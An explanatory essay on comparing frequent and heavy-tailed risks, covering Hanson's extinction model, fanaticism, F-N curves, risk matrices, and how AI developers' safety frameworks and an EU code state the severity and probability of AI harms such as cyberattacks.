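### Hanson's model of disasters and extinction

When harm is measured in deaths, the world's population is the upper limit. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson showed that outcomes near that limit matter a great deal.

Hanson collected published tail indices (alpha) for deaths from several kinds of disaster: about 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 0.58 for hurricanes, and 0.41 for wars and earthquakes. When alpha is below 1, the largest events account for most of the expected deaths. With an alpha of 0.41 and no limit except the world's population, about 90% of expected war deaths come from wars that would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

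The same calculation gives the same result for earthquakes, which is hard to believe, because an earthquake shakes only one region. Hanson warned that these power laws are known to apply only within the range of the data and treated them as a reference case. He also thought that many of the deaths in a very large disaster would come from the social collapse that followed.

To extend the model to extinction, let *S* be the death toll that the power law would give without any limit, *T* the world's population and *D* the actual number of deaths. A hard limit means that everyone dies once *S* reaches *T*:

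D = the smaller of S and T

This makes sense if survival depends almost entirely on the strength of the disaster. If people's chances also depend on where they live, how healthy they are or what they have stored, Hanson's soft limit is more plausible:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Under the soft limit, a disaster with *S* equal to *T* kills half of humanity, and *S* must be 99 times *T* to kill 99%. Hanson assumed that humanity would die out if fewer than 100 people survived near one another. For disasters that follow the same power law as wars, the hard limit gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year, or about 10% over a century. The soft limit gives about 1 in 500,000 per year, or about 0.02% over a century. We can't tell from past wars which is closer to the truth, because none came near the limit.

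*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* argues that extinction would be fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people, because about 800,000 would survive. A high chance of an enormous death toll therefore does not imply a high chance of extinction.

### Is extinction worse than its death toll?

A war that killed everyone would have only slightly more victims than one that killed 99% of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between those two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that killed 99%. He reasoned that survivors could rebuild, and humanity might then last for a very long time.

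Hanson considered the loss of future generations a great harm in addition to the deaths. He acknowledged that humanity might have been about to end anyway, and that another species might eventually evolve a society we would respect. Some philosophers object that people who never exist cannot be harmed by missing out on life. Others doubt that the future would contain more happiness than suffering, in which case its loss might not be bad overall.

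These judgements can decide the ranking of A and B. Suppose harm means deaths, the hard limit applies, and an incident that kills all 8 billion people also prevents 800 billion future lives. If we count each of those lives as a death, B's expected harm rises from 998 to about 2,020 a year. With 80 trillion future lives, it rises to about 103,000. B's expected harm would then far exceed A's, even though B would produce such an incident only once in 780 million years. With the soft limit, future lives would add less than one death a year, because B would almost never leave fewer than 100 survivors.

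### Fanaticism

If we rank options by expected value, any chance of a benefit, however small, is better than a given certain benefit as long as the uncertain one is large enough. Philosophers call theories with this implication fanatical. For example, a tiny probability of affecting the future can outweigh any ordinary benefit if the possible future is large enough.

Harris's *Summary*, an overview of work by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, gives the example of a £1,500 donation. The money could buy mosquito nets that would probably save a life, or fund computer simulations of brains that might let valuable life continue indefinitely. The simulation project is probably physically impossible, but its expected value could still be higher than that of the nets.

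Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that avoiding this conclusion has worse consequences. Many people who could save one life for certain would accept a 1% smaller chance of success to save a thousand times as many. If they accept the same trade 1,375 times in a row, they end up with less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving an astronomical number of lives. Someone who rejects fanaticism must normally refuse one of these trades, although each looks attractive by itself.

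Wilkinson also argues that a non-fanatical theory must let our choices depend on remote events we cannot affect. For example, if extra lives count for less when the world already contains more good, a donor might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features: it is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories recommend giving up something good and certain for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. Timid theories allow someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Non-transitive theories can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

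One way to avoid recklessness is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, but this leads to timidity. Such a limit is a moral judgement about how much deaths can matter, unlike the limit of 8 billion deaths, which is a fact about how many people exist.

Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result depends on how we divide up the risk. A 1% chance per year is about 1 in 36,500 per day, so someone who ignored every chance below 1 in 10,000 would ignore this risk if they considered each day separately, but not if they considered the whole year. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, notes that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for protecting the distant future without also undermining the case for wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer reactors. But Kokotajlo also thinks it naive, given how much people disagree,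 to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

Many tail risks are far more likely than an incident expected once in 780 million years. The IPCC calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5%. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, meet this definition. He attributes about half or more of the expected loss from climate change to its tail. The worry about fanaticism is therefore a poor reason to ignore a 1% risk, but a better reason to distrust a ranking that depends on the 780-million-year incident.

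### The case for frequent harms

Frequent harms are almost certain to happen, and people can measure whether a programme reduces them. A's yearly total varies by only about 45, so a programme that prevented 10% of its incidents, or 100 deaths a year, would have a visible effect within a few years. If another programme halved the number of B's incidents above 1,000, the chance of a decade without one would rise only from 61% to 78%, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the programme worked.

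The programme for B could still be the better choice. The table assumes that all three programmes cost the same.

| Programme | Expected deaths prevented per year, no limit on severity | With a limit of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 10% of A's incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Prevent 10% of B's incidents above 1,000 | 55 | 30 |
| Prevent half of B's incidents above 1,000 | 275 | 150 |

A programme's value depends on how much harm it prevents, and a risk's share of total harm is a poor guide to that. For example, Nordhaus argues that if no policy could stop the worst asteroid impacts, they should not affect policy, even if they made up almost all of the expected loss. Past spending also matters, because people usually take the cheapest effective measures first, so the next million dollars may achieve little for a problem that already gets a lot of attention. This can favour either a neglected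 tail risk or a neglected frequent harm.

Some measures reduce the harm from both small and large disasters. Hanson notes that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones, so preventing small ones may be the best way to prevent large ones. In other cases the two goals conflict. Staying put until told to move is good advice in a small fire in a tall building, but it proved fatal for many people in the World Trade Center. Nuclear weapons may discourage small wars while making the largest ones worse.

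### Is the worst 1% one kind of event?

Even if most expected harm comes from the worst 1% of scenarios, those scenarios may have little in common. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* makes this point about risks of suffering on a vast scale (s-risks). In 2007 the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth, but they were more than three million people who had made their money in many industries. Similarly, in a well-known collection of American English texts, 0.27% of the different words account for half of all the words used, but that is still 135 words. A plan to prevent 135 kinds of catastrophe would have to be broad.

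The poorest 60% of Americans owned less than 5% of the wealth, so a tax collector with few staff could reasonably ignore them. Someone trying to reduce future suffering could likewise give less attention to scenarios that contain little of it, without having to choose a single worst case.

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that a broad approach may prevent more harm than a narrow one even when the tail is heavy. Some measures reduce many risks at once, and each risk may have a few cheap precautions nobody has taken yet. A narrow plan also depends on identifying the worst scenario correctly, and that scenario may be one nobody has thought of. The Center does not claim that the broad approach is always better.

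## How can risks with different tails be compared fairly?

Counting incidents is enough to rank some risks. A fair comparison of the rest also has to cover how often large incidents happen, how large they could get, and what could cause many of them at once.

### When is a count good enough?

Counting incidents is a fair way to compare sources of risk with similar average severity if severity has a light tail or a low upper limit, incidents are independent, the process that produces them is stable, and the record is long. Each condition has a simple test.

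One test of severity is the worst recorded incident's share of the total harm. In a typical decade, the worst incident from source A causes about 0.1% of the harm from that source, while the worst from source B causes more than 10%. A small share should be backed by a physical reason why severity can't go much higher, because the worst incident may not have happened yet.

When incidents are independent and their rate is constant, the variance of the yearly counts roughly equals their mean. Software product C, whose failures are unrelated, averages 100 failures a year with a variance of 95. Product D, which fails only when a faulty update reaches every customer, has the same mean but a variance of 190,000. Most ten-year records of D contain no failures, however, so besides comparing the variance with the mean, an analyst should list anything that could cause many incidents at once.

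One way to test stability is to split the record into two equal periods and compare the number of events in each. If the rate hasn't changed, the two counts will usually differ by less than twice the square root of their sum. Counts of 200 and 230 pass, because they differ by 30 and the limit is about 41. The test can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet, such as attackers finding a new method.

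We can use the same rule to check whether a record is long enough to rank two sources. If one has 30 incidents and the other 20, the gap of 10 is below the limit of 14 and could easily be due to chance.

Falls from ladders pass all four tests well enough for most purposes. Nearly every fatal fall kills only one person, and falls are independent. The yearly number changes slowly, as the population ages or ladders improve. At 400 deaths a year, a ten-year record contains about 4,000 deaths, so the yearly average estimated from it has a typical error of 1.6%.

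### F-N curves and the limits regulators draw

If a source fails one of these tests, an analyst needs more of its exceedance curve. An F-N curve is the version for deaths, usually on logarithmic scales, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Some regulators draw a limit line on the graph and expect a plant's curve to stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general formula:

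F(N) ≤ C / N^k

*C* is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill anyone, and *k* sets how steeply the line falls. When *k* is 1, the line has a slope of −1, and accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Dutch line for industrial plants has a *C* of 1 in 1,000 per year and a slope of −2, so accidents that kill ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Accidents that kill at least 100 people are then acceptable at most once in 10 million years. With a slope of −1 and the same *C*, the limit would be once in 100,000 years.

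TU Delft calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and a slope of −2 risk averse. The usual justification for the steeper line is that the public reacts more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. The name "risk neutral" is slightly misleading because a plant exactly on the −1 line has a tail index of 1, so its expected deaths are infinite unless something limits the size of an accident. For a plant exactly on the Dutch line, which has a slope of −2, about 99% of expected deaths come from accidents that kill fewer than 100 people.

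Suppose one system kills one person every 100 years on average and another kills 100 people at once every 10,000 years. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year. By a line with the Dutch *C* but a slope of −1, both kinds of accident happen ten times too often. By the Dutch line itself, which has a slope of −2, the first still happens ten times too often, but the second happens a thousand times too often.

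Another way to penalise large accidents, proposed by a Dutch advisory committee, is to add three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. TU Delft gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 for both systems above, but the second should be 1.0 because all 100 people die together. The second system's score is therefore about ten times the first's. This method fails for very heavy tails, whose standard deviation can be infinite.

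A limit for each plant also doesn't limit the national total. If 1,000 plants were all exactly on the Dutch line, an accident that killed at least ten people would happen somewhere about once a century.

Countries differ in how they use such limits. British industry widely uses a 2001 guide from the Health and Safety Executive, according to Burnup and Smith. The guide divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The Dutch limit is 500 times stricter for accidents of that size, but plants can exceed it if the authorities give reasons. Germany required safe distances based on reference accidents, without assessing frequencies, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. The reference accidents excluded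 larger ones such as the collapse of a tank.

### What if the curves cross?

In the next table, two invented plants have accidents that kill exactly 1, 10 or 100 people. The figures are chances per year.

| Deaths (at least) | Plant P | Plant Q | Limit, slope −1 | Limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
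| 100 | none | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

P has ten times as many fatal accidents as Q and slightly more expected deaths, about 2.0 per thousand years compared with 1.6. But Q is 50 times as likely to have an accident that kills ten or more people.

A regulator using the slope of −1 would act on P, whose curve is at twice the limit at one death, and leave Q alone. A regulator using the slope of −2 would probably act on Q first, because its curve is at a hundred times the limit at 100 deaths. Which plant ranks as riskier depends on how much worse 100 deaths in one accident are than 100 deaths in separate accidents, which is a moral and political question. Regulators could rank the plants without answering it if one curve were below the other at every number of deaths.

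### Can a risk matrix rank them?

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a curve. It is a table with frequency bands along one side and severity bands along the other, and the colour of each cell, usually green, yellow or red, shows its priority. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) notes that many people believe these colours reflect an underlying numerical ranking.

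*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) proved that risk matrices often can't compare risks correctly. Cox counted a ranking as correct if it matched the order of expected harm. By that standard, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and it can give the smaller risk the higher rating.

Suppose a risk matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale in half. A hazard in the lower half of both scales is "low", and one in the upper half of a single scale is "medium". Suppose also that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, so more frequent hazards are milder. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is "low", and its expected harm is 0.14. One with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is "medium", but its expected harm is only 0.09. The matrix gets the order wrong for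 every pair of one "low" and one "medium" hazard, so tossing a coin would give a better ranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes an example from Cox in which a matrix used for military equipment ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

Frequent mild harms and rare severe ones have exactly this pattern, so matrices are least reliable for the comparisons that heavy tails make difficult.

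Cox also set three conditions for colouring a matrix consistently: every red hazard should have more expected harm than every green one, a tiny change in frequency or severity should never turn green directly into red, and cells with similar expected harm should share a colour. In a matrix with at least three colours, every cell in the lowest frequency band must then be green. None of these cells can be red, because the band includes hazards with frequency, and therefore expected harm, close to zero. The other two conditions rule out yellow. A consistent matrix therefore gives its lowest priority to any hazard in the rarest band, however severe.

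People who still use risk matrices mostly defend them as an aid to discussion. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that they have many limitations but finds that they keep workshops on track, make priorities more consistent and display complex information quickly. Talbot also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them.

Better inputs help but don't remove the errors Cox described, since two precisely measured hazards can still land in the wrong cells. A better design makes each band ten times the one before and colours the cells along diagonals. Hazards on neighbouring diagonals can then be misranked by up to a factor of ten, but hazards two or more diagonals apart are always ranked correctly. An open-ended top band, such as "more than a million deaths", removes this guarantee. As TU Delft points out, a matrix also generally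 doesn't add up separate events as an F-N curve does, so splitting one red hazard into many small ones can turn it green.

### How do AI developers and regulators state severity and probability?

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do or help someone do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm, but it gives no probability of that harm before or after the increase.

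OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, also includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI says it estimates both severity and probability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the framework only describes capabilities for these risks.

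Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks comes closer to using expected harm. The threshold, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but doesn't define that scale in numbers. The paper also shows how differently companies can treat similar abilities. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards after rating the model's capability "High". Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

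Developers sometimes describe overall risk in words rather than numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. Ratings in words can also be hard to justify. A review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for the risks of automating AI research.

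The European Union's voluntary code for the most advanced models is more demanding. The chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign the code to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance because companies usually estimate only capabilities.

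However, the estimates don't have to be numerical. A company can use a probability distribution or a range of percentages and euros, but also a risk matrix with an entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must then compare their estimates with tiers they set in advance. Those tiers must refer to model capabilities but don't have to include risk estimates. A company could therefore estimate a probability and still base its decision on a capability test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on risk measures for advanced AI and no specific guidance on presenting estimates without hiding their uncertainty.

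### What supports the numerical estimates?

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods used for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, then place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as powers of ten. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

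Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact probabilities because AI has too little history to support exact figures. They also can't combine the failure rates of parts, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did, because a neural network has no comparable parts. Broad bands show the uncertainty better than a precise guess would, but if both likelihood and severity are known only to within a factor of ten, expected harm is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The bands also still depend heavily on the assessors' judgement.

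Other researchers have built numerical models of misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks each scenario into how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm a successful attack does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks and separates the ways AI could help, such as enabling more attacks or making each one more likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues note that human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the study's nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses.

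Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if it were publicly available. They start by estimating that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Simulated network attacks provide some evidence about success rates, but most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. They decline to give a number for biological weapons because existing tests mostly measure knowledge and there is too little evidence about the later, physical stages of an attack.

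| Source | Severity | Probability | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | For new weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No number | Capability tests and written arguments |
| OpenAI's governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion per incident | No published number | Capability tests and expert judgement |
| EU code | Company must estimate it | Company must estimate it, but may use words | Tests, incident data and risk models |
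| Wisakanto and colleagues | Bands | Bands | Tests and assessors' judgement |
| Anterola and colleagues, cyberattacks | Dollars | Included in expected harm | Cybercrime surveys, simulated attacks and assumptions |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests checking such models against real damage. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and none appears, something is wrong. That check wouldn't work well here because an extra $67.9 billion is only 14% of the $500 billion baseline, and estimates of that baseline vary by a factor of ten.

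### A reporting format for AI cyberattacks

The table below compares the yearly harm that AI would add through low-skill attacks, such as phishing and common malware, with what it would add through skilled attacks, such as ransomware and intrusions by states. The expected-harm figures come from Anterola and colleagues. They don't estimate how often incidents of each size would happen, so the counts and frequencies are illustrative.

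For low-skill attacks, the count is based on an assumed average loss of about $19,300, the average across 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024. For skilled attacks, it is based on assumed Pareto-distributed losses of at least $100,000, capped at $100 billion. The first figure in each pair uses an alpha of 1 and the second an alpha of 1.5.

| Item | Low-skill attacks | Skilled attacks |
|---|---|---|
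| Incidents per year | about 2.6 million | about 12,000 or 61,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $49.7 billion ($9.9–99 billion) | $18.3 billion ($3.7–37 billion) |
| Frequency of losses above $1 billion | none, by assumption | 1.2 a year, or once in 16 years |
| Frequency of losses above $10 billion | none, by assumption | once in 8 years, or once in 520 years |
| Assumed upper limit per incident | $500 million | $100 billion |
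| Shared causes | The same AI models, ways around their safeguards, stolen passwords | The same, plus software updates that many companies install |
| Harm avoided by preventing 10% of incidents of every size | $5.0 billion a year | $1.8 billion a year |

Low-skill attacks are roughly 40 to 200 times as common as skilled attacks, but their expected harm is only 2.7 times as large. Skilled attacks account for all the losses above $1 billion.

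The intervals for expected harm reflect only uncertainty about the $500 billion baseline, which raises or lowers both figures together, so their overlap doesn't make the order uncertain. The intervals don't include the greater uncertainty, which is in how Anterola and colleagues divided the harm between types of attack. They describe this division as a modelling choice.

The columns are not independent because they share causes. Criminals can use passwords stolen by phishing to start a ransomware attack, so preventing low-skill attacks would also prevent some skilled ones. Anterola and colleagues leave out this link for simplicity.

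The limit for low-skill attacks may be too low. In 2000 a student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread by email and caused damage estimated in the billions of dollars. If AI helped beginners write similar programs, the first column would also need a tail.

The last row isn't enough to decide where to spend the next dollar, because nobody has published what either reduction would cost. Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are already most mature against low-skill attacks, so further gains there might be harder to achieve, but they present this as their own judgement. The benefit of a reduction also depends on how heavy the tail is. A programme that stopped only skilled attacks costing more than $10 billion would prevent about $4 billion of harm a year if alpha is 1, but only about $45 million if alpha is 1.5.
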